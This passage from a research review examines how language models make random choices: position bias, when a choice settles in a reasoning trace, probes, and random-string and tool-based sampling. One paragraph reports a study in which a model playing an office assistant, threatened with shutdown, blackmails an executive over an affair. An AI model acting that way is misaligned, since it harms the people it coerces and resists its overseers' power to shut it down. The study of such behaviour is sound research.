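| Qwen3.8, immediate | 58.7% | 35.5% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3.8, reasoning | 60.9% | 47.6% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 4, immediate | 78.4% | 54.1% | 54.6% |
| Gemma 4, reasoning | 65.7% | 50.1% | 48.9% |
| Nemotron 3.5, immediate | 49.9% | 49.7% | 25.9% |
| Nemotron 3.5, reasoning | 81.9% | 50.0% | 47.5% |

Reasoning mostly removed the preference for particular letters, but it gave Nemotron a strong preference for the first position. Position mattered most when the payoffs gave the models no reason to favour one action over another. Gemma 4 did have a reason when it played as Row at k = 4 and k = 8, and it chose Top in all 40 replies to 65 of the 72 prompt versions, regardless of order.

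*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) reports a similar effect in four smaller models. Asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering raised the estimated position bias in Llama 3.1 8B from 0.17 to 2.63, and also raised it in Ministral 3 and Gemma 2. In Qwen 3 8B the bias changed direction, from 0.31 to −1.14. The paper suggests that the reasoning traces may add new biases or justify the existing one.

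Given Gemma 4's tendency, a caller could get an even mix by shuffling the options before each call, and the randomness would come from the shuffle.

### When the choice becomes fixed

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues measured each trace's commitment time, the earliest point, as a fraction of the trace's length, after which one answer keeps a probability of at least 0.8 until the end. Across sixteen open models and four sets of questions, the standard deviation of this time was 0.40. Differences between traces by the same model on the same set of questions accounted for about 64 percent of the variance, and average differences between models accounted for about 16 percent. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions had earlier commitment times, on average, than the versions they were built from.

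Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues sampled one trace per question, so the 64 percent combines chance differences between traces with differences between questions. They may also have measured commitment later than it happened. They sampled 16 continuations at each point, and an answer had to appear in at least 13 of them to reach the threshold. An answer with a steady true probability of 0.9 would still miss the threshold at about 7 percent of the points, and each miss would delay the measured commitment.

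If a trace left a 30/70 choice to the final draw, neither option would reach the 0.8 threshold, so the trace would have no commitment time. Measuring commitment on Foster's stated probabilities would show directly whether models leave the choice open until that draw.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut reasoning traces after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. Its confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. In one model's answers to mathematics problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. A Gemma 4 model often reached the boundary after 13 to 23 percent of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent. The text after the boundary often contained doubts and rechecks, but these hardly changed the answer.

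To test this, the researchers changed 20 percent of the numbers either before or after the boundary in gpt-oss-20b's traces. The answer stayed the same in 95 percent of runs when the changes came after the boundary, and in 61 percent when they came before it. The comparison is somewhat biased toward their conclusion, because when they changed the earlier numbers they also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no later text that might have corrected the errors.

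These sudden jumps are compatible with the gradual effect of the hint. Macar and colleagues let the model finish reasoning, while Scalena and colleagues made it answer immediately, and these two measures can change at different times. Scalena and colleagues also excluded questions that the model answered correctly without reasoning, so their results don't show how often the choice is settled before the trace begins.

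### The case that the choice comes first

On the opposing view, a model often settles on a choice before it writes anything, then writes reasoning to justify it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls such a choice a pre-committed answer. It reports that before the reasoning starts, a simple statistical classifier, or probe, can predict the final answer from the model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing text. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes cases where the written reasoning is often sound, but the model ignores it and gives the answer it had already chosen.

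Some of the strongest evidence concerns actions. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether two small reasoning models would call a tool, meaning an outside function such as one that sets the volume. A probe predicted whether the model would call a tool before the first reasoning token, scoring above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and test. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random case with a tool call above a random case without one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

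They then changed the activations by adding or subtracting the average difference between the cases with and without a tool call. This reversed between 7 and 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model and test. The new trace often argued for the new decision. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool could set the volume. The model originally explained that it couldn't play music, but with the changed activations it reasoned that the right action was to set the volume to 100.

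These results show that a trace can contain a plausible argument for a choice that had another cause. They are weaker evidence that the model had made its choice before writing the trace. Esakkiraja and colleagues kept changing the activations while the model wrote, so they did not isolate the effect of its initial state. In the model they tested both with and without reasoning, the strongest changes also reversed more decisions with reasoning, for example 62 percent against 29 percent. There would be no obvious reason for this difference if the choice were already settled and the trace only restated it.

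Predicting a choice from the initial state is also less impressive if the prompt largely determines the choice. This is the main point of *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026). Earlier studies had predicted from a model's first few tokens whether it would solve a mathematics problem. Bulut reconstructed one such predictor, which scored 0.849 after four tokens when tested across many problems. It scored only 0.496, no better than guessing, when it had to separate successful from failed attempts at the same problem. Its higher score came from recognizing which problems were hard.

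Bulut also tested whether traces contain breakthroughs that a fresh attempt could not reproduce with the same total number of tokens. Only 1 of 178 combinations of problem and model met the criteria. The path still mattered, because continuing a long trace succeeded more often than starting again in all nine exactly matched comparisons. In 148 cases, four attempts from the same starting point gave mixed results, and in 55 of these the model still had between three and five successes after eight attempts. Bulut tested two small models on problems with correct answers. A free choice between two letters has no correct answer for different traces to converge on, so the relative influence of the problem and the path could be different.

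Before a model draws its first token, its activations depend only on the prompt, so they are the same in every call with that prompt, apart from small numerical differences. They can make one answer very likely, but they can't be the reason one call ends in A and another in B. That difference has to come from the tokens the model then draws, in the trace or in the answer.

The difficulty of the task also matters. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared what a probe could read from a model's activations with what another language model could infer from the written text. On easier questions that mostly required recall, the probe could identify the final answer long before the text revealed it. On difficult science questions, the probe and the second model improved at closer to the same pace. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped models after the first step of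 their reasoning and found that they already gave the correct answer in fewer than 5 percent of the trials they eventually got right.

A probe may find an answer in a model's activations that the model would not give. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested models on arithmetic with carrying by making them answer at successive points in the trace. The models usually became stably correct only near the end. The paper recommends comparing probe results with the answers a model prefers at each point, and checking whether those preferences last.

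Foster's models differ in whether reasoning appeared to change their choices. When the stated probabilities were unequal, Gemma 4 made the same choices with and without reasoning, so its traces may only have justified a choice the prompt had already fixed. Qwen3.8's answers varied when it answered immediately but not when it reasoned first, so its traces, or the instruction to write them, must have changed the choice.

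### Separating causes from justifications

When a trace seems to cause the choice, the most direct test is to move part of it into a prompt that usually leads to a different answer, as Macar and colleagues did with the hints. If the answer changes, the moved text influenced it. The researcher has to cut the trace off before its conclusion, or the model may simply repeat it.

A second test removes a stated reason. This is harder than deleting a sentence because the model may write the same idea again later, so Macar and colleagues resampled repeatedly until the idea no longer appeared. In their scenario, a model acting as an office assistant reads that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In some traces, the stated reason for blackmail was the need to survive. These statements disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling, and removing them had almost no effect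 on the rate of blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

Replacement sentences that the researchers wrote or copied from other traces changed the decision much less than ones the model had generated at that point. A small effect from an artificial edit is therefore weak evidence that the text doesn't matter. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) also reports that changing a single step usually has no meaningful effect, because the rest of the trace contains enough information to recover the answer.

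In Foster's game, a researcher could remove every mention of joint earnings from traces that end in Left. If the model then played Left less often, joint earnings would be a cause of the choice, and otherwise only a justification for it. To test the initial state, she could alter the activations before the first token and restore them before the model starts writing.

Text can also influence an answer without being a good argument for it. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models on school mathematics problems paired with the reasoning for unrelated problems. The models still correctly answered 82 percent of problems like those in their training, although none of the reasoning they wrote was valid. Models trained on reasoning with some words shuffled did almost as well as those trained on clean reasoning, even on harder problems.

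A model's choices can miss the intended probabilities whether the prompt or the reasoning trace settles them. If the prompt alone settles the choice, identical calls will all give the same answer. If remarks in the trace settle it, the share of each answer depends on how often the model makes those remarks. The shares could also be exactly right even when most of the trace is justification. For example, a model meant to choose A 30 percent of the time would do so if 30 percent of its traces began with a word that favoured A and the rest of each trace only defended that start.

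## Random draws made inside the reasoning text

A person without dice could choose A 30 percent of the time by glancing at a clock and picking A during the first 18 seconds of any minute. A language model usually has no clock to look at, but it can write a number in its reasoning trace and apply a rule to it:

1. Write a random number u between 0 and 1.
2. Answer A if u is below 0.3, and B otherwise.

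Each completed trace almost determines the choice, but across traces the choices still occur in the right proportions if 30 percent of traces contain a number below 0.3.

### Inventing a single number

When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o 200 times for a uniformly random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78 percent of calls, and 85 of the 100 numbers never came up. When the range was 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97 percent of calls. When told not to pick 42, it avoided that number but chose 37 about half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in every call. GPT-5.4 was the least repetitive of the six models they tested, and its most common answer, 73, made up 11 percent of its answers.

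No rule can turn GPT-4o's whole numbers into a 30/70 choice, because the option it assigns to 42 will come up at least 78 percent of the time.

Decimals are more varied but still bunched. GPT-4o's decimals between 0 and 1 averaged 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.11, and all of them fell between 0.27 and 0.76. If they follow a bell curve, about 84 percent lie between 0.4 and 0.7 and only 1 percent lie below 0.3. Under the rule "answer A when u is below 0.3", the model would therefore choose A about 1 percent of the time instead of 30. If the rule were to answer A when u is above 0.7, the model would choose A about 9 percent of the time, although both rules would give 30 percent if u were uniform.

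Someone who knew this distribution could move the threshold. About 30 percent of the decimals should fall below 0.495, so "answer A if u is below 0.495" would give roughly the right mix. But the invented numbers change with the task. In one test, Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o write the range of u that belonged to each option, then a value of u, then the answer. Across five target distributions, the average u varied from 0.35 to 0.47. When the target was 70 percent A and 30 percent B, A's range ran from 0 to 0.7. All the invented numbers were between 0.23 and 0.65, so the model answered A every time, even though it applied the rule correctly.

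The model did not always apply the rule. With five equally likely options, its answer matched the invented number in only 37.5 percent of replies. With five options whose target probabilities were 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10 percent, the answer matched in 20 percent of replies. On the other three targets, the answer matched the number in at least 97 percent of replies.

Asking for many samples in one reply gives proportions much closer to the target. When GPT-4o wrote lists of 20 samples, the total variation distance from the target was at most 0.05 for each of the five distributions. The model can balance a list as it writes, just as it can balance separate choices when it sees a record of them. But the items are not independent draws. GPT-4o alternated between heads and tails, and its ten lists for each target had almost the same order. Gu and colleagues found that the first value in such lists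 did not follow the target distribution across many lists, so a caller who needs one answer would still have to pick an item at random.

### Applying a number from outside

A language model can do the arithmetic needed to turn a random number into a random choice. Gu and colleagues put a random number in the prompt, such as 0.6394, and asked for a random choice among seven colours. In one reply, Qwen3-32B divided the interval from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts and chose purple because the number fell in the fifth part, which was assigned to that colour. It then checked the result by multiplying the number by seven and rounding down.

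Repeats of the test used different supplied numbers and models of different sizes. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters chose among ten digits in a way that a statistical test could not distinguish from a uniform distribution. The four models that passed all had the same test result, as expected if they had converted the same supplied numbers without mistakes. The two smallest models failed. Converting the numbers to a bell curve takes a harder formula, and only models with at least 8 billion parameters passed that test. Qwen3-32B also handled a choice among four directions with probabilities of 20, 40, 30 and 10 percent.

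Models can also work through a pseudo-random number generator in their reasoning text. The generator is a fixed calculation that turns a starting number, called a seed, into a number that looks random. Given the generator's code and a seed, but no way to run the code, Qwen3-8B wrote the same digit as the real program in 97.5 percent of cases, while the 1.7-billion-parameter version did so in 21 percent.

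When Gu and colleagues instead asked the models to choose their own seeds, the bias returned, because the models favoured certain seeds. A generator always produces the same result from the same seed. If a model picked 42 as its seed in 78 percent of calls, the digit produced from 42 would come up in at least 78 percent of calls, however good the generator was.

### Writing a string instead of a number

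Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, replace the single number with a string of characters. They prompt the model to start by writing a complex random string with no obvious pattern. The model must then reason about the question, base every probabilistic decision on the string, use all of the string's content, and give its answer. They do not tell the model how to turn the string into a choice, so it has to devise a method.

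One simple method turns a string into a choice using the standard numerical codes for characters. Suppose the intended distribution is 30 percent A and 70 percent B, and the model writes the string k7Qd. The codes of these characters are 107, 55, 81 and 100, which add to 343. Dividing 343 by 10 leaves a remainder of 3. If remainders of 0, 1 and 2 mean A and the other seven mean B, the answer is B. If the last character had been c, with code 99, the sum would have been 342 and the answer would have been A.

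Misaki and Akiba print a trace in which DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write long reasoning traces, used this method to simulate a fair coin. It wrote 32 characters, counted 13 with odd codes, concluded that the sum was odd and answered tails. For unequal probabilities it more often used a rolling hash, a calculation in which the order of the characters also matters. In another trace, it simulated a coin with a 30 percent chance of heads. It started from zero and, for each character, multiplied the running total by 256, added the character's code and kept the remainder after dividing by 100. The result was 29, which is below 30, so it answered heads.

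The model has to write out this calculation, because otherwise, according to the paper, a reasoning model may make up a result without using the string. The exact wording of the prompt matters less, since a two-sentence prompt worked about as well for DeepSeek-R1 as the full instructions.

### Why many poor draws can make one good one

The strings are not very random. Both strings in these traces begin with a digit, a lowercase letter and a capital, and contain "!p" and "@z". They can still produce a nearly fair choice because the sum combines many separate draws.

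Suppose each character independently has a 70 percent chance of an odd code. If the model used one character to choose between odd and even, the split would be 70/30. The sum of two characters is even if both codes are odd or both are even, which has a probability of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If r is the probability of an odd code, the sum of n characters is even with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2r)ⁿ / 2

With r = 0.7, this gives 46.8 percent for three characters, 49.5 percent for five, and a value within a hundredth of a percentage point of 50 percent for ten. Each new character multiplies the remaining bias by 0.4. A character that never varies multiplies it by 1, which leaves the bias unchanged.

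When a model invents a decimal such as 0.5513 and compares it with 0.3, the first digit nearly always decides the result, and GPT-4o rarely writes a first digit below 3. Summing characters instead gives each one the same influence, so a strong bias in one position can't determine the choice if other positions vary.

Misaki and Akiba prove a general version for M equally likely options. For each position i in the string, take the remainder of the character's code after division by M, and let d(i) be the total variation distance between the distribution of that remainder and a uniform one. If M is a prime number and the characters are independent, the distance between the distribution of the model's choices and the uniform distribution is at most

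(√(M − 1) / 2) × 2d(1) × 2d(2) × … × 2d(n)

For two options and characters with a 70/30 split, each d(i) is 0.2, and the bound gives exactly the biases calculated above. The product shrinks exponentially with the length of the string if most of the d(i) are below one half. Counting a finite number of answers adds an error that no string can remove. By the theorem, this error is at most about 0.14 for a fair coin and 100 calls, with 95 percent confidence.

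When the probabilities are unequal, such as 30% for A and 70% for B, the model draws a number from a larger set of equally likely numbers, say 0 to 99, and assigns 30 of the numbers to A and 70 to B.

The independence assumption is questionable, because a language model chooses each character after reading the ones before it. A second theorem allows this dependence but assumes that every character in the alphabet keeps at least some small probability at each position, whatever came before, and that the model converts the string with a hash function picked at random from a suitable family. The error then also shrinks exponentially as the string gets longer.

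To check these assumptions, Misaki and Akiba analysed how each character depended on the one before it in 5,000 strings by DeepSeek-R1, averaging 45 characters each. After some characters, the least likely next character had about a tenth of the probability it would have if all 167 characters were equally likely. If that minimum held after every possible beginning of a string, the second theorem would give an average error below 0.01 for a coin toss and about 0.05 for a draw from 100 numbers. They also found that whether a character's code was odd or even was almost independent of the codes up to three positions earlier.

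The rules models devise don't fully meet the theorem's conditions. In the rolling hash above, 256 and 100 are both multiples of 4, so the remainder when the result is divided by 4 depends only on the last character. This flaw is nearly harmless here, because even if the last character never varied, the chance of a result below 30 would be 28 or 32 percent instead of 30, as long as the other characters varied enough.

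The string also keeps the choice open for longer. If the model begins its reasoning by noting that B is more likely, the choice may be settled within a sentence. If it instead sums the string's character codes, the probability of A can stay near 0.30 until it writes the last few characters, because any of them can change the remainder. The randomness all comes from the decoder, so identical calls at a temperature of zero would give the same answer.

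### Results with random strings

The table gives total variation distances for two of the five targets that Misaki and Akiba tested, averaged over ten sets of 100 calls. One is a coin with a 30 percent chance of heads. The other is a choice among nine options, one with a probability of 36 percent and the rest with 8 percent each. The comparison prompt also included an instruction to reason before answering, but no instruction to write a string.

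| Model | Coin, no string | Coin, string | Nine options, no string | Nine options, string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.297 | 0.062 | 0.638 | 0.245 |
| GPT-4o | 0.300 | 0.108 | 0.633 | 0.222 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.280 | 0.131 | 0.230 | 0.148 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.296 | 0.045 | 0.609 | 0.109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.262 | 0.043 | 0.458 | 0.137 |
| Random number generator | – | 0.040 | – | 0.128 |

A model that always answered tails would have a distance of 0.30 on the coin, and most of the models came very close to that distance without a string. With a string, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as a real random number generator. GPT-4o and o4-mini-high improved greatly but were still off by more than 10 percentage points. All five models date from 2024 or 2025.

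In another test, DeepSeek-R1 chose among 2 to 64 options. The strongest alternative was to rotate among 50 paraphrases of the prompt and shuffle the options. This worked well when the options were equally likely, because it cancelled out preferences for particular positions, but less well when their probabilities differed. Putting a new random string in each prompt also helped. With unequal probabilities, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better using strings it had generated itself, perhaps because their lengths and characters made the arithmetic easier.

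The method also worked in rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to find patterns in an opponent's play. The programs saw the full history of each 100-game match, but the model did not. When the model used random strings, its average score was close to zero. It did worse when prompted for equilibrium play with no mention of strings, and worse still when it could choose its moves freely.

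Longer strings helped only up to a point. On the nine-option task, DeepSeek-R1's distance from the target was 0.446 with 8 characters, about the same as with no string, and it fell to 0.222 with 16 and 0.141 with 24. It then rose to 0.264 with 128, which Misaki and Akiba attribute to a growing chance of arithmetic errors. The poor result with 8 characters does not fit the theory well, because 8 would be plenty if the characters were independent and only moderately biased. Short strings may repeat much more often than independent draws would, or the model may use cruder rules for them.

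Writing a string doesn't help if the model's rule for choosing ignores most of it. QwQ-32B's results for a fair coin were slightly worse with strings than without, with the average distance rising from 0.050 to 0.066, though a difference this small could be chance. The researchers examined 1,000 of its replies and found that 947 of the strings began with the digit 7. In 50 replies the model had looked only at the first character. Of those 50 strings, 45 began with 7, and they led to 43 tails and 2 heads. These 45 replies would move the overall share of tails by only about two percentage points.

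Small models sometimes can't do the necessary arithmetic. Qwen3-1.7B did much worse on a fair coin when it used strings than when it didn't, although strings improved its results on the 30/70 coin. Small models with more training in reasoning improved more consistently.

### Letting the model accept or reject

In verbalized rejection sampling, a method by Xiao and colleagues, an ordinary program proposes an answer and the model decides whether to keep it. It adapts a standard technique for sampling from a target distribution P with the help of an easier distribution Q. A program draws a value x from Q and keeps it with probability

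A(x) = P(x) / (M × Q(x))

where M is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x). If it rejects x, it draws again. The values it keeps follow P exactly.

Suppose the target distribution gives 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7, and Q is a fair coin. Then M is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. A proposed 0 is always accepted, since A(0) = 0.7/(1.4 × 0.5) = 1, and a proposed 1 is accepted with probability 0.3/(1.4 × 0.5) = 3/7. Out of 1,000 proposals, about 500 zeros and 214 ones remain, and 30 percent of these 714 values are ones.

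In the verbalized version, the prompt describes P and Q in words and gives the proposed value. The model reasons, then replies T to accept the value or F to reject it. Over 101 target probabilities, Llama 3.1 70B's average error fell from about 20 percentage points to 6. Perfect sampling would give an error of about 3 points. GPT-4.1-nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 72B also improved, and in most cases the error fell by more than half.

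This is surprising, because the model still has to make a random decision whenever A(x) is below 1. Part of the explanation is that the outside coin supplies some of the randomness. With a target of 0.4, a model that always chose whichever of accepting and rejecting was more likely would accept every proposal, since A(1) is 2/3. Its answers would be split evenly, an error of 10 points, compared with 40 if it always answered 0. Averaged over all targets, its error would be about 14 points instead of 25. With a target of 0.3, however, it would reject every 1 and return only zeros, just as it would without the method. Llama's error was 6 points, so its decisions to accept must have varied. Models that nearly always choose the most likely option could gain much less from the method.

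Xiao and colleagues also bounded the effect of a biased decision. If the model's acceptance probability is off by at most c, and only for the value x that it should sometimes reject, the total variation distance from the target is at most

Q(x)Mc / (1 − Q(x)Mc)

For a target of 0.3 and c = 0.1, this is about 0.075, compared with 0.1 if the model made an error of the same size when choosing directly.

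To separate the effect of the wording from that of the outside coin, the researchers always proposed a 1 and adjusted the target so that the correct acceptance probability ranged from 0 to 1. Without the coin, Llama's average error was 12 points, so the wording alone accounted for a good part of the improvement, though the reason is unclear. Llama's reasoning usually got the acceptance probability wrong by leaving out M. When told to include M, Llama calculated the probability correctly, but its error rose from 12 to 18 points without the outside coin and from 6 to 7 points with it.

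The method needs a random draw from outside the model for every proposal, and the caller must try again after each rejection. With a target of 0.3, it takes 1.4 calls per answer on average. A caller who can supply a coin toss could just as easily supply a random number between 0 and 1, which many models can convert into a choice in a single call.

### Random numbers from a tool

Foster tested how much an outside draw helps current models by giving them a tool that returned a new random number between 0 and 1. The prompt said the model could use the tool if it found it useful, for up to four draws. The first two columns below give the average error, in percentage points, on the nine stated probabilities when the models reasoned. The last column gives the average gap between their choices and the equilibrium in asymmetric matching pennies when they had the tool.

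| Model | Stated probabilities, no tool | Stated probabilities, tool | Game, tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 18.7 | 1.0 | 5.4 |

When the probabilities were stated, the models requested a random number from the tool in more than 99 percent of decisions, and the remaining errors are about what chance would produce. When the probabilities were unequal, Qwen3.8 chose the less likely letter 667 times in 3,840 replies, and perfect sampling would give 666. Without the tool, it never chose that letter after reasoning. The models could therefore follow the instruction once they had a good random number.

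The outside number has to be new in each call. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python code, and the models called the standard random function. The results were the same from run to run, probably because the environment started the generator from a fixed seed. Telling the models to set the seed from the current time solved the problem for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 models did not always follow the instruction. Calls made at almost the same moment could still produce some numbers more often than others.

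A caller can also have a program make the draw instead of the model. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o write down the probabilities and used a program to sample from them, which kept the total variation distance below 0.05 on all five targets. With this method, the model's reasoning can still change the probabilities, but it can't replace the draw with a fixed choice.

In Foster's game, the models had to decide whether to randomize. At k = 2, where the payoffs favoured neither action, Gemma 4 requested a random number in 98 percent of decisions. At k = 4 and k = 8, where Row's prize for Top against Left was larger, it did so in 7 percent. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate fell from 100 percent at k = 2 to 38 percent at k = 8, and Qwen3.8's fell from 96 percent at k = 2 to 62 percent at the two higher prizes. These models requested random numbers mostly to break ties. When the larger prize gave them a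 reason to prefer one action, they often chose it without a draw, and they remained exploitable.

Requesting a random number is not enough to ensure equilibrium play either. Nemotron 3.5 requested one in 94 percent of decisions at the higher prizes, but its choices as Column were still far from equilibrium. It followed stated probabilities almost perfectly with the same tool, so it was probably drawing from the wrong distribution. Haiku requested a number in nearly every decision and came within about two percentage points of equilibrium on average, a gap close to what chance alone would produce.
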